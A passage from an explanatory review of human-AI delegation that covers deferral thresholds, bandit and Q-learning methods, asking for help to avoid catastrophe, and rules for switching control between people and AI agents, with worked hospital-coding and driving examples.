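The X-ray results probably overstate the benefit, because the researchers took the pattern of decline from a study of radiology residents over a working week and exaggerated it to make the methods easier to tell apart. The image results are more convincing, because the researchers also replayed the real answers of three people who had labelled the images. The gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, though the last was too small to distinguish from chance.

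Most of the improvement on images came from learning how the expert's performance usually changes over time. Withholding all feedback about the expert's recent answers lowered performance by at most 0.36 points, and a version with a separate deferral function for each time step did about as well as the version with memory. A hospital could therefore get much of the benefit by measuring its coders' error rates by hour and adjusting the threshold accordingly. Feedback was more useful when the expert departed from the usual pattern, such as during a sudden lapse.

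*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models a human whose accuracy depends on how much work she has already done, so each case passed to her can make her less accurate on later ones. In a simulation where her accuracy fell from above 90% to below 50% within 80 steps, methods that didn't plan for this decline lost much of their performance.

*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that learns while it works, when the pool of experts changes and the system sees only whether the option it chose was right. The paper measures *regret*, the extra loss compared with using the best fixed rule from the start. Under its assumptions, regret over *T* decisions grows no faster than T^(2/3), so halving the bound on average regret per decision takes eight times as many decisions. Under a stronger condition,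 where one option is almost always clearly the best, the bound on total regret grows as √T, and halving the bound on the average takes only four times as many decisions.

To learn about options it would otherwise ignore, the system sometimes chooses at random among all possible answers and all available experts. In the general version, it does so for about 10% of decisions around the thousandth case. The main test sorted news articles into four categories, so a random answer was right fairly often. A hospital has thousands of possible codes, so nearly all random choices would be wrong. Randomising only between the AI's best answer and the coders would be safer.

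### What the records must contain

Each training record needs the case as the AI sees it, the human's decision, and a right answer that does not come from the same human. For chest X-rays, Mozannar and colleagues suggest using the consensus of three or more radiologists as the truth and another radiologist's reading as the human decision. If the hospital treated the coder's own codes as the truth, she would appear to make no mistakes. The threshold would rise from 0.75 to 0.80, as under Chow's rule, and the AI would learn to copy her mistakes.

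Such records are expensive because someone has to pay for both the human decision and a reliable answer. A single decision per record also shows only whether the coder was right that time, so the program has to pool similar records to estimate her chance of being right. If it has 20 records of a rare type and her true error rate on them is 15%, the estimate has a standard error of 8 percentage points, and the threshold for those records is just as uncertain.

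Mozannar and Sontag had simulated human answers for 5,000 images and none for another 50,000, so they trained a model on the first set to predict where the human would err in the second. The resulting system was right on 96.3% of test images, compared with 95.1% for a system whose parts were trained separately and 95.2% for the simulated human alone.

Filtering cases can also make the records out of date. They usually come from a time when the coder handled every case, but once the rule takes effect, she sees mostly hard cases and may tire sooner. If her accuracy falls, the right threshold falls too, as it does when she loses practice. The old rule then still sends her some cases that the AI could handle at a lower expected cost.

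The hospital can notice this decline if someone checks her codes, but an improvement is easier to miss. Mou and colleagues point out that a system that rarely defers gets almost no evidence that the human has recovered, and suggest deferring occasionally to find out.

The function that chooses who decides can also misjudge unfamiliar cases, because it too has learned from the old records. If the hospital opens a burns unit, the function might handle burn records like the skin infection records it has seen, on which the AI did well, and leave them to the AI. Consistency doesn't prevent this, because it concerns only cases from the same population as the training data. As a precaution, the hospital could send any new type of record to the coder until it has enough results to estimate the error rates of both the AI and the coder.

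A system with a low average loss can also treat some groups unfairly. Mozannar and Sontag compared how often tweets in African-American English and other tweets were wrongly flagged as offensive or hateful. The rate was higher for African-American English by 23 percentage points with the AI alone, 3 with a simulated human alone, and 45 with the two combined by separate training. An organisation therefore has to test the combined system, even if it has already tested each part.

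### When people delegate by category

In learning to defer, a program looks at each case and chooses who decides. With a shopping agent or a self-driving mode, the user makes that choice, and she may not see the details that make a case easy or hard for the AI. In *Designing Algorithmic Delegates*, Greenwood, Levy and colleagues (2025) assume that she sorts cases into categories she can recognise. She delegates a whole category if the AI's average loss in that category is lower than her own.

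Their numerical example has four human categories and four machine categories. Suppose it describes a shopping agent. The user knows the type of purchase, the agent knows the state of the market, and the right price limit in dollars depends on both:

| | Market A | Market B | Market C | Market D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase type 1 | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Purchase type 2 | 0 | 8 | 40 | 0 |
| Purchase type 3 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
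| Purchase type 4 | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |

All 16 combinations are equally likely, and the loss is the squared difference from the right limit. The user does best on her own by setting the limit for each row to that row's average. Her loss is then 272 for types 1, 2 and 4, and zero for type 3, where the right limit is always $40.

The agent that is most accurate on its own sets the average of each column: $14, $12, $40 and $10. The user delegates types 1, 2 and 4 to it and keeps type 3, for an average loss of 54.5 over all purchases. But the $40 limits for type 3 raise the agent's averages even though she never delegates that type. An agent built only for the other three types sets limits of $5.33, $2.67, $40 and $0. She delegates the same three types to it, and the average loss falls to 5.3. If the second agent handled all four types alone, its average loss would be 268, compared with 202 for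 the first.

Greenwood and colleagues prove that designing the best agent always reduces to choosing which categories to build it for. Once the designer has chosen the best set and optimised the agent for it, users delegate exactly those categories. This agent's advantage over the most accurate standalone agent can be arbitrarily large.

Finding the best set is hard because adding one category changes the agent's actions in all the others. With 20 categories there are more than a million possible sets. Greenwood and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, so unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the number of possible situations. The problem becomes manageable if the user or the agent sees only a few features that the other doesn't. It is also manageable if the right action is a sum of two parts, one depending on what the user sees and the other on what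 the agent sees, and the two kinds of information are suitably independent.

A company might instead release a general agent, see which cases people delegate to it, retrain it on those cases and repeat. Each round improves the result or leaves it the same, but the process can stop at an agent that is better than similar agents but not the best overall. In one of the paper's examples, the final agent takes nearly the opposite actions from the best one because early users happened to delegate a different category of cases. But in simulations where the right action was a linear function of independent features, repeated retraining came close to the best result as the number of features grew.

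A company may want people to use its agent as much as possible, but Greenwood and colleagues show that the agent people delegate to most often can be arbitrarily worse for them than the best one. Users would still be right to delegate the categories they do, given the agent on offer, so high usage is weak evidence of a good design.

The model assumes that users know whether the agent outperforms them in each category. If users misjudge the agent as participants did in the study by He and colleagues, they will delegate some categories in which the agent does worse than they would. Greenwood and colleagues say their model can include such biases, but that their results may not hold when it does.

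## Refining the threshold by reinforcement learning

A hospital that has just bought an AI may have no records to learn from. It can still learn from results as it works, by delegating some records, keeping others and shifting towards whichever choice turns out cheaper. This is a simple form of *reinforcement learning*, in which an algorithm tries actions, receives a reward after each one and gradually favours those with higher rewards. If the reward is the value of the outcome minus the human cost, the hospital's rewards are −$12 when the coder gets a record right, −$72 when she gets it wrong, −$60 when the AI gets it wrong and zero when the AI gets it right. The decision about one record doesn't affect the next.

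### Two options with unknown averages

Herrmann and colleagues describe repeated delegation as a *bandit* problem, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler faces several machines and can learn how well each machine pays only by playing it. In their "delegation bandit", one machine stands for delegating and the other for deciding oneself.

Always choosing the option with the better average so far is risky. Suppose the AI is right on 90% of records, so delegating costs $6 on average and the coder costs $15. If the hospital delegates the first record and the AI gets it wrong, the AI's average is −$60. The hospital then gives every later record to the coder, never learns that the first result was bad luck, and pays an average of $9 more per record than if it delegated. To avoid this, it has to *explore*, or sometimes choose the option that currently looks worse.

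The *upper-confidence rule* explores by giving each option a bonus for being little tried. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the rule chooses the option with the highest value of

average reward + √(2 ln T / n)

Here *T* is the total number of decisions and *n* is the number of times the option has been tried. For rewards in dollars, the bonus has to be multiplied by the range of possible rewards, which is $72 for the hospital. With 10,000 records, an option's bonus is about $31 after 100 tries and $6 after 2,500. The hospital would give the coder about 640 of the 10,000 records, which would cost roughly $5,800 more than delegating them all.

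A fixed trial of 100 records per option would have cost only $900 extra and would almost always have picked the AI. The upper-confidence rule is more useful when nobody knows in advance how far apart the options are, because it keeps testing while the averages are close.

In preliminary simulations by Herrmann and colleagues, the rule converged on the better of the two options. They call this unsurprising, since each option in their model has a fixed average reward.

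The options can also be amounts of delegation. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity in Matching Tasks* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2025) studied the assignment of 20 patients to ten appointment times with two places each. An algorithm assigns the patients it is most confident about and leaves the other *b* to a person, and the upper-confidence rule learns the best *b*. Because *b* can be 0 or 20, the best *b* does at least as well on average as either the algorithm or the person alone.

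They collected 6,400 completed tasks from 800 participants and applied the method to the results. The combination did better than either the participants or the algorithm alone. The participants had more accurate information than the algorithm but only two minutes per task, conditions that favour sharing the work. The reward counted patients who would use their appointments but did not account for the participants' time. The rule would therefore leave twelve patients to a person rather than eight if that meant slightly more patients used their appointments, however much work the extra four caused.

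### Learning a threshold with Q-learning

A bandit with two options learns whether to delegate records in general, but a threshold requires separate estimates for different levels of confidence. *Q-learning* keeps a table with one number, Q(s, a), for every combination of a state *s* and an action *a*. For the hospital, a state could be a band of AI confidence together with the record's criticality, and the actions are to delegate the record or keep it. After each decision, the algorithm updates the entry it used:

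Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The reward is *r*, and α is the step size, which sets how far one result moves the entry. The term with γ adds the value of the best action *a′* in the next state, *s′*. Since the hospital's records are separate cases, γ is zero and the update becomes

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r − Q(s, a)]

If α is 1/*n* for the *n*th result, the entry is exactly the average of the rewards so far. Suppose the hospital delegates four ordinary records on which the AI reports about 80% confidence, and the AI gets only the second one wrong:

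| Delegated record | Reward | Update | New entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $0 | 0 + (0 − 0)/1 | $0 |
| Second | −$60 | 0 + (−60 − 0)/2 | −$30 |
| Third | $0 | −30 + (0 + 30)/3 | −$20 |
| Fourth | $0 | −20 + (0 + 20)/4 | −$15 |

The entries are unreliable until they average many results. If the coder keeps four similar records and gets them all right, the entry for keeping is −$12, and keeping looks better than delegating. If she then gets a fifth one wrong, the entry falls to −12 + (−72 + 12)/5 = −$24, and delegating looks better.

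With enough results, the learned threshold is the confidence at which the two averages cross. In this example, the AI is overconfident and the coder also finds the low-confidence records harder:

| Reported confidence | AI right | Coder wrong | Average if delegated | Average if kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 55% | 20% | −$27.00 | −$24.00 |
| 0.70 | 65% | 12% | −$21.00 | −$19.20 |
| 0.80 | 73% | 8% | −$16.20 | −$16.80 |
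| 0.90 | 88% | 5% | −$7.20 | −$15.00 |

The averages cross at a reported confidence of about 0.78. The AI's overconfidence raises this threshold and the coder's extra errors lower it. The crossing point reflects both effects, so the hospital doesn't have to measure either one. Records with a higher error cost need their own rows, because an AI error on one of them produces a much larger negative reward.

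Finding the exact crossing point takes a lot of data. If the AI is right 72% of the time and the coder 95%, delegating a record costs $16.80 on average and keeping it costs $15. Costs vary so much from record to record that the hospital would need about 1,100 delegated records and 1,100 kept ones to distinguish this $1.80 gap from chance with reasonable confidence. A table with ten confidence bands, three levels of criticality and two choices has 60 entries, so a small hospital might never have enough records to fill it.

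Learning is faster if the right answer is always revealed. The method in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) keeps an average reward for each of the two possible decisions, at every pair of human and AI confidence levels. Since the right answer is revealed after each decision, the method can calculate the reward the other decision would have received and update both averages, so it doesn't need to explore.

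### A calculated threshold and a learned one

Kumar and Chakraborty (2026), in *Prescribing Partnership*, propose calculating a threshold from decision theory and then refining it by Q-learning. In their "Dynamic Delegation Boundary Framework", delegation depends on the AI's epistemic uncertainty and the criticality of the task. They tested the framework on clinical coding with a customised language model, and Q-learning moved the threshold from the calculated 0.75 to about 0.72.

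The system raised the F1 score from 0.74 to 0.82. F1, which has a maximum of 1, combines the share of assigned codes that are correct with the share of correct codes that the system assigned. Effort fell by 45% and cognitive burden by 37%. The fall in burden was 1.45 standard deviations, which is very large for a change in how people work. The abstract omits the reward, the assumed costs, the sample size and what scored 0.74, so it is hard to judge the gains or to tell whether the difference between 0.72 and 0.75 is more than chance.

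Whether the closeness of the two thresholds is independent confirmation depends on where the reward came from. Suppose an error costs the hospital $200, because insurers fine it, but its managers assume $60. The formula then gives 0.75. If the Q-learning reward also charges $60 per error, the learned threshold will settle near 0.75 too, although the correct one is 0.89. Agreement between the methods can't reveal that the costs are wrong if both use the same assumed costs. It does check the arithmetic and, if Q-learning uses real outcomes, the assumed error rates.

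The small difference is equally hard to interpret. In the hospital's example, several changes would each move the threshold from 0.75 to 0.72:

- a human cost of $13.80 instead of $12;
- an error cost of about $52 instead of $60;
- a coder who is wrong on 8% of records instead of 5%;
- an AI that reports 72% confidence when it is right 75% of the time.

A manager who sees only the new threshold can't tell which of these happened. The refinement also has little effect on the total cost. Using 0.75 when 0.72 is correct affects only the records between the two, and costs at most 0.03 × 60 = $1.80 for each. If one record in twenty falls in that range, the refinement saves less than ten cents per record on average. If Kumar and Chakraborty's costs were similar, most of their improvement probably came from delegating selectively, and little from the Q-learning.

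### What the reward leaves out

A learning algorithm maximises whatever the reward contains, so leaving a cost out of the reward has the same effect as setting it to zero. If the hospital's reward counted only errors, the learned threshold would be 0.95, the coder's own accuracy. A record on which the AI is 90% likely to be right would go to the coder, because her expected error cost is $3 and the AI's is $6. Including her time, giving her the record costs $15, so the hospital loses $9 on each such record compared with using the AI.

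People respond to their own rewards in the same way. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models a person who applies the delegation threshold with her own effort as the human cost, so she may follow an AI that is less accurate than she is. The paper treats this as overreliance and proposes a bonus for independent decisions. The bonus makes sense for an employer who cares only about accuracy. But if the coder's effort is a real cost to the hospital, a bonus that fully offset it would lead her to code some records herself that the hospital would rather delegate.

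The largest test of learned policies with people, *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues at Harvard, 2024), used Q-learning to decide how an AI should help someone choose between two sets of exercises for a fictional person. The system could give no help, an explanation without a recommendation, a recommendation with an explanation, or help on request. People always made the final decision, so the policy chose what help to give and never delegated the decision to the AI.

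To collect data, the researchers gave 142 people randomly chosen kinds of help on 24 decisions each. The state had 64 possible values, which combined the topic of the question, whether the AI was right, how well the person had done so far and whether the person scored high or low on "need for cognition" (how much someone enjoys thinking hard). With four kinds of help, the table had 256 entries, with about 13 decisions for each. One policy maximised correct answers with γ = 0, so it essentially compared averages. Another used γ = 0.99 to maximise how well people later did without help.

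New participants then tried the policies, 316 in one experiment and 964 in another. In both, people made more correct decisions with the accuracy policy than when the AI always gave a recommendation and an explanation. Among participants with a high need for cognition in the smaller experiment, 75% of decisions were correct, compared with 71.4% for the AI alone and 59% for people alone. The learning policy taught people more than the accuracy policy did only among participants with a low need for cognition in the smaller experiment.

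The accuracy result depends on information that a real system wouldn't have. The state included whether the AI's recommendation was correct, and the policy mostly showed correct recommendations and gave no help when the AI was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic. Simple delegation could have done much better with the same information. If the AI had decided the 71.4% of cases that it got right and people had decided the rest with their usual 59% accuracy, about 88% of decisions would have been correct.

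The reward also left out the effort people spent, so the policy would accept any amount of extra work for a small gain in accuracy. The study did show that a reward can include a person's later skill, which matters if delegation makes skills fade. Harvard's engineering school reports Buçinca's view that the findings bear on laws such as the EU's AI Act. These laws call for human oversight on the assumption that adding a person will reduce errors, but a carelessly designed interaction between the person and the AI could undermine that oversight.

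### Errors that nobody discovers

If the coder keeps a record, the hospital can also have the AI code it, without using the result, and compare the two codes. The hospital may never find out whether the code for a delegated record was right, and it records any error it doesn't discover as a success in the table.

Suppose the hospital discovers only half of all errors, whether the AI or a person makes them. In its data, each error then seems to cost $30 on average, and the learned threshold falls to 0.55. On records where the AI is right 60% of the time, delegating appears to cost $12 and keeping the decision $13.50, but the true costs are $24 and $15. More data won't correct this, because every new batch of results has the same bias.

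Checking a random sample of delegated records does correct it. If the coder checks 5% of them and finds every error in that sample, each error should count as 20. The estimate is then right on average, though it varies a lot when the sample is small. Checking only the suspicious records would not work, because the hospital would have no way to estimate the errors among the others.

Saketos and colleagues calculate their pessimistic estimate of the AI's accuracy separately for each confidence level. After *n* reviews, they take the lowest accuracy *q* that satisfies

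n × [a ln(a/q) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − q))] ≤ ln T + ln ln T

Here *a* is the share of reviewed answers that were right, and the expression in square brackets measures how poorly *q* fits that share. Suppose the AI is right on 90% of reviewed records and *T* is 10,000. The low estimate is 0.39 after 20 reviews, 0.70 after 100 and 0.77 after 200. With a threshold of 0.75, the hospital would start delegating such records after about 158 reviews. At $9 each, these reviews cost about $1,420 for that confidence level.

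They prove that the total loss from learning grows only with the logarithm of the number of cases, as long as the AI's accuracy at each level is clearly above or below the threshold. Levels close to the threshold take longer to classify, but misclassifying them causes less loss, and none if the accuracy is exactly at the threshold.

### Adjusting the threshold after each case

An algorithm can move the threshold directly instead of estimating averages. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, do this for agents that can ask a person or a tool for support. They want to limit *missed support*, the share of cases in which support would have improved the result but the agent acted alone. Under the best rule, the agent asks for support whenever the probability that it would help is above a threshold.

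The agent gives each case a score that estimates this probability. It always asks if the score is at or above the current threshold, and asks with a small probability μ if the score is below it. These random requests are necessary because the agent learns whether support would have helped only by asking. After a request that did help, the threshold changes by

−(η/p) × [(1 − p) × B − α]

In this formula, *p* is the agent's probability of asking, and *B* is 1 if the score was below the threshold and 0 otherwise. α is the target for missed support, and η sets the step size. If support didn't help, the threshold stays the same.

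Suppose μ is 0.1, α is 0.2 and η is 0.01. If a random request below the threshold helps, the threshold falls by 0.07, so the agent will ask more often. If a request above the threshold helps, the threshold rises by 0.002. The downward step is larger to make up for the nine in ten similar cases in which the agent didn't ask. The two movements balance when 22% of the helpful cases have scores below the threshold. The agent still asks in a tenth of those, so it misses 20% of the helpful cases, as intended.

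The guarantee requires no assumption about how cases arise, so it holds even if the AI or the cases change. But it is weak until the agent has seen many cases where support helps. With the values above and a 10% chance that the guarantee fails, the limit on missed support is about 91% after 1,000 such cases and 26% after 100,000.

In experiments, missed support settled near its target much sooner than that. Kiyani and colleagues tested three models on medical diagnosis, questions about tables, household planning and mathematics. Left to themselves, the models were poor judges of when to ask. On the mathematics problems, where support was advice from a stronger model, the results were:

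| Model | Asked for support | Support would have corrected the answer | Share of those cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 28% | 17% | 71% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 65% | 4% | 14% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 53% | 13% | 37% |

The researchers then set the algorithm's target to each model's own rate of missed support and compared how often the algorithm and the model asked. The algorithm asked less often in all 12 combinations of model and task when its score was learned from a numerical summary of the task, but it sometimes asked more often when the score was the model's own confidence. The models are older, so current agents may judge better when to ask.

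The target replaces the error cost and the human cost, but someone still has to choose it. It also ignores cases in which support does harm. On the diagnosis task, Qwen-2.5-7B was right 37.4% of the time alone and 36.9% with support. Support corrected 10.6% of its diagnoses, so it must have changed about 11.1% from right to wrong. An agent that tried to catch every helpful case on this task would request a lot of support without becoming more accurate.

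### When the AI changes

A running average gives old results the same weight as new ones, so it responds slowly when the AI's quality changes. Suppose the AI was right on 90% of 1,000 delegated records in one confidence band, and an update then reduces this to 60%. Delegating now costs $24 per record, but the average cost is still close to $6. The average takes about another 1,000 records to pass $15, and by then the hospital has lost $9,000 compared with switching immediately.

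With a constant step size, old results gradually lose weight. With α at 0.02, the entry would pass $15 after about 35 records, on average. But the entry never settles. If the AI is right 78% of the time, delegating saves $1.80 per record, but the entry is typically off by about $2.50, so the hospital would keep switching between the AI and the coder for no good reason. A constant step suits bands where the two options have very different costs. Where the costs are close, a plain average is better, at least until the supplier announces a new version.

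Dang and colleagues let the experts change but assume that the relation between a case and its right answer stays the same. A new edition of the diagnosis codes can change that relation, so when one comes out, a hospital should not rely on its old averages for the affected records.

### Exploring when one error is grave

All of these methods learn partly from mistakes. If an error costs $6,000 and the AI is right 90% of the time, a trial of 100 delegated records has an expected loss of $60,000, compared with $31,200 for the coder. The hospital can avoid the extra $28,800 by having the AI code the records in the background while the coder still decides. But this shows only what the AI would have chosen, so it is less informative for an agent whose actions change what happens next.

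Some mistakes can't be recovered from. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that most learning algorithms with regret guarantees essentially try every behaviour and assume that all mistakes are recoverable. The paper instead evaluates an agent by the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round. An agent that is 99.9% safe in each of 1,000 decisions would look almost perfect on average reward, but it has only a 37% chance of getting through all of them without a catastrophe.

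In one model, an agent can ask a mentor a limited number of questions. Any algorithm for the agent provably either keeps asking constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, unless the mentor's way of deciding is simple enough to learn by standard methods. In that case, the agent can do almost as well as the mentor while asking less and less often.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) applies the idea to settings where an action can have permanent effects. Its agent asks for help in situations unlike any it has experienced, so it learns which actions to avoid without trying them. This requires the agent to recognise unfamiliar situations. For example, an agent familiar with skin infection records wouldn't ask for help with burn records if it mistook them for skin infection records.

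Reinforcement learning can also take place before anyone uses the system. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, a later version of the Harvard paper, recommends learning from existing data, partly because people can then inspect the policy before it affects real decisions. The data still has to contain examples of each action, and choosing help at random to collect them is harmless in an exercise quiz but not in an operating theatre. For rare decisions with high stakes, Herrmann and colleagues recommend calculating whether to delegate instead of learning it by trial and error.

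## When to hand over control and take it back during a task

In driving and long programming jobs, each action affects the decisions that follow, whereas giving one record to the hospital's AI doesn't make the next record easier or harder. A car that changes lanes too late has fewer safe options a second later, and a software agent that misreads a failing test may edit the wrong file and then misread the result of that edit too. The supervisor of such a task has to consider both who should act now and what situation that choice will lead to.

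### Counting future costs

A *Markov decision process* is the standard model for tasks like these. It consists of the possible states, the actions available in each state, the cost of each action and the probability of each next state. The next state may depend only on the current state and action, so the state has to include anything from the past that still matters, such as who is in control.

The best choice minimises the cost of the current step plus the expected cost of all later steps. A driver has to count those later costs, although the hospital could leave them out when it used Q-learning.

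Suppose an AI is driving on a busy road, where its expected loss is 6 per minute. On a clear road, its expected loss is 1. A human driver costs 3 per minute on either road, including the effort of driving, and changing drivers costs 4. The best choice depends on what comes next:

- With one minute left, the AI should keep driving, at a cost of 6. Switching would cost 4 + 3 = 7.
- With two minutes left on a road that stays busy, the human should take over, for a total of 4 + 3 + 3 = 10 instead of 12.
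- With two minutes left and a probability *q* that the road clears after the first, leaving the AI in control costs 12 − 5q on average, and switching still costs 10. The AI should keep driving if the road is more than 40% likely to clear.

A rule that compared only the two drivers' costs for the current minute would choose the human in all three cases.

### Two thresholds instead of one

Suppose a programmer and an AI agent are working through a long job together. Each step has the same costs and human error rate as a hospital record, including an error cost, *L*, of $60. If switching were free, the agent should act whenever its probability of being right, *p*, is above the usual threshold of 0.75.

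Now let each switch cost *k*, and let *n* be the number of steps for which *p* is likely to stay about the same. Switching from the programmer to the agent saves (p − p\*)L on each of those steps, so it is worthwhile only if the total saving is more than *k*. The same reasoning applies to switching back, which gives two thresholds:

Hand over when p > p\* + k/(nL)

Take back when p < p\* − k/(nL)

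If a switch costs $9 and each value of *p* usually lasts for three steps, the programmer should hand over control when *p* is above 0.80 and take it back when *p* is below 0.70. Between these thresholds, whoever has control should keep it. If each value usually lasts for ten steps, the thresholds are 0.765 and 0.735, because there is more time to recover the cost of switching.

The gap prevents pointless switching. If *p* alternated between 0.72 and 0.78, a programmer using the single threshold of 0.75 would switch at every step, paying $9 each time to save $1.80 on every second step.

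The thresholds need not be equally far from 0.75. A programmer who takes over has to read what the agent has done, but may need only a sentence to hand the job back. If taking over costs $15 and handing back costs $3, the threshold for taking over is about 0.67 and the threshold for handing back is about 0.77. The formula still ignores the chance that a switch will soon have to be reversed.

*Calibrating World Action Models* (2026) describes a robot controller with two thresholds. A fast model proposes the robot's next few movements, and a second program gives a calibrated probability that they will succeed. If that probability is below the first threshold, an agent based on GPT-6 Astra takes over, works out where the objects are and moves them. The fast model makes a new proposal after each of the agent's actions, but regains control only when the estimated probability reaches the second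 threshold, which can be higher than the first. Both controllers are AI systems, so switching between them doesn't interrupt a person.

People can also take control when no rule has assigned it to them. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) therefore models the human's tendency to override the robot. The robot keeps control if human control would reduce future costs only slightly. If the reduction is larger, the human is likely to take over unilaterally, and if it is larger still, both sides agree to the switch. When the human is in control, the robot can take over only by mutual agreement.

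### Learning who should drive

Both thresholds require knowing how well each party performs, and early work on switching control tried to learn this during the task. Balazadeh Meresht, De and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans*, modelled a team in which a program decides at every step whether a human or a machine acts. The cost of each step has three parts:

cost = c′(state, action) + c_c(who is in control) + c_x(who is in control, who was in control before)

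They are the loss from what happens on the road, the cost of using that driver and the switching cost.

Given an accurate model of how the drivers and the road behave, a program can find the best policy by calculating backwards. It starts with the last step, when there are no future costs, and finds the driver with the lowest total cost for each combination of state and driver already in control. It then moves back one step at a time, adding the costs already calculated for the possible next states. The two-minute driving example used the same method. Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues' simulation has about 1,900 states, two drivers and ten steps, so the full table has about 37,500 entries.

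At first, the drivers' behaviour is unknown, so the program keeps a range of plausible behaviour for each driver in each state, and a similar range for how the road responds to each action. The width of these ranges shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations. Before each trip, the program plans as if the most favourable behaviour within the ranges were true. For example, if a human has avoided an obstacle in seven of ten attempts, the plausible range might be 40% to 95%, and the program would plan with 95%. The plan works if the human is that good, and otherwise the program collects evidence that corrects its estimate.

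This optimism has the same purpose as the bonus in the upper-confidence rule. The regret bound grows with the square root of the total number of steps, up to a logarithmic factor, so the average regret per step shrinks towards zero. But optimism about an unproven driver is dangerous in real traffic, though acceptable in a simulator.

The simulated road has three lanes. The penalty is 0 for driving over clear road, 2 for grass, 4 for a stone and 10 for hitting a car. The researchers trained the machine on roads that started without traffic, so it drives almost perfectly on those and worse in heavy traffic. The "human" is a formula that estimates the penalty for each square ahead, with random noise, and steers towards the lowest estimate. It makes small mistakes far more often than serious ones. With a noise level of 2, it would choose grass over clear road about 24% of the time, but would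 choose hitting a car over clear road only about once in 5,000 choices.

Over 20,000 simulated trips, the program learned to use the machine in light traffic and switch to the human when traffic increased. When human control and switching carried no penalty, it used the human more often in heavy traffic. Its total regret grew more and more slowly, while the regret from using only the human or only the machine grew in proportion to the number of steps. A standard learning algorithm did about as well with a single team, but the program did much better with ten different human drivers because it learned about the road separately from the drivers and could share what it learned about the road between teams.

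Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues assume that switching doesn't change how anyone drives, but they acknowledge that this is often untrue of people. A driver who has been looking away for ten minutes may drive worse just after taking over. To represent this, the state would have to include the time since the human last drove.

### Stepping in only when something goes wrong

A program that decides at every step who should drive may interrupt people constantly, even if it is penalized for each switch. In *Optimizing Delegation in Collaborative Human-AI Hybrid Teams*, Fuchs, Passarella and Conti (2024) instead trained a "manager" program that acts only at the start of a trip and when the car breaks a rule, such as driving too fast or getting too close to another vehicle. Each time, the manager chooses a driver, possibly the same one, who keeps control until the next violation.

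The manager learns from a reward at the end of each trip:

reward = [destination reached] − tanh(δ × Σ ρ_x c_x)

Here *ρ_x* is how often violations of type *x* occurred, and *c_x* is their weight, which is 5 for speeding, 20 for getting too close and 75 for a collision. The tanh function keeps the total penalty below 1, and δ sets how quickly the penalty approaches that limit. The paper lists δ as 300. Taken literally, this value would bring the penalty close to its maximum after almost any violation, so the weights would hardly matter.

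The simulated car has to cross an intersection without traffic lights while two other cars mostly do not try to avoid it. Both the human and the AI driver follow programmed rules, and the researchers impaired their vision in different ways. Some drivers failed to see cars in the dark or in fog, some were distracted, and some overlooked cars of a certain colour. When one driver could detect every car, the manager learned to rely on that driver. When the drivers were more evenly matched, the team's performance reached 187% of the better driver's performance alone in the best case, which was not typical. For example, a team at that level would complete 75% of trips if its better driver alone would complete 40%.

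Fuchs, Passarella and Conti (2024), in *Optimizing Risk-averse Human-AI Hybrid Teams*, also tested the manager in grid worlds, where they could calculate the best possible result. A team had to reach a goal square without entering a failure square, and the manager intervened whenever the team got too close to a failure square. In most tests, the path length and the number of interventions were at or near the optimum. The grid had no other moving agents, so these results don't show that the driving policy was close to optimal.

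A manager that waits for a violation before changing drivers intervenes less, but it can act too late. Fuchs and colleagues note that a driver's decisive mistake, such as failing to slow down, comes before the collision it causes. The limits on speed and distance therefore have to leave enough time for a new driver to respond, and more time if that driver is human.

### When the AI's quality is hidden

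The models so far assume that everyone can see the current state. In practice, a supervisor may not know whether an agent is on a part of the job it handles well. A *partially observable* Markov decision process replaces the unknown state with a belief, which is a probability for each possible state, and updates the belief as evidence comes in.

Return to the programmer and the agent. On parts of the job that suit the agent, it gets 95% of steps right, and on the others it gets 60% right. The programmer sees after each step whether it was right, and starts out 80% sure that the current part suits the agent. The agent is therefore 88% likely to get the next step right. If it makes an error instead, Bayes' rule gives a new belief of

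(0.05 × 0.80)/(0.05 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.20) = 0.33

The job also moves on. Suppose that after each step there is a 10% chance of leaving a suitable part and a 20% chance of leaving an unsuitable one. The belief for the next step is then 0.33 × 0.9 + 0.67 × 0.2 = 0.43. With the thresholds of 0.80 and 0.70, control changes as follows:

| What has happened | Belief that the next step suits the agent | Chance the agent gets it right | Who should act |
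|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 80% | 88% | Agent |
| One error | 43% | 75% | Agent |
| A second error in a row | 26% | 69% | Programmer takes over |
| Five steps by the programmer | 60% | 81% | Programmer hands back control |

The agent does nothing during the programmer's five steps, so its improved prospects come entirely from the assumption that difficult parts end. If the agent had a lasting fault, the programmer would hand back control just as soon and discover the fault only through new errors.

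*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, by Matthew Dixon, applies this approach to investment. The hidden state is mainly the condition of the market, and the AI's past reliability is a separate input, though Dixon notes that the hidden state could also represent reliability. The belief in state *i* at time *t* is

b_t(i) = q_t(i)Π_t(i) / Σ_j q_t(j)Π_t(j)

*Π_t* is the previous belief, adjusted for how markets usually change, and *q_t* contains the AI's own probabilities for each state. In the simulations, the state with the highest belief was correct 54.6% of the time.

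The model doesn't choose between the AI and a human. Instead, it gives the AI a share of authority, α, between 0 and 1:

action taken = α × AI's recommendation + (1 − α) × reference recommendation

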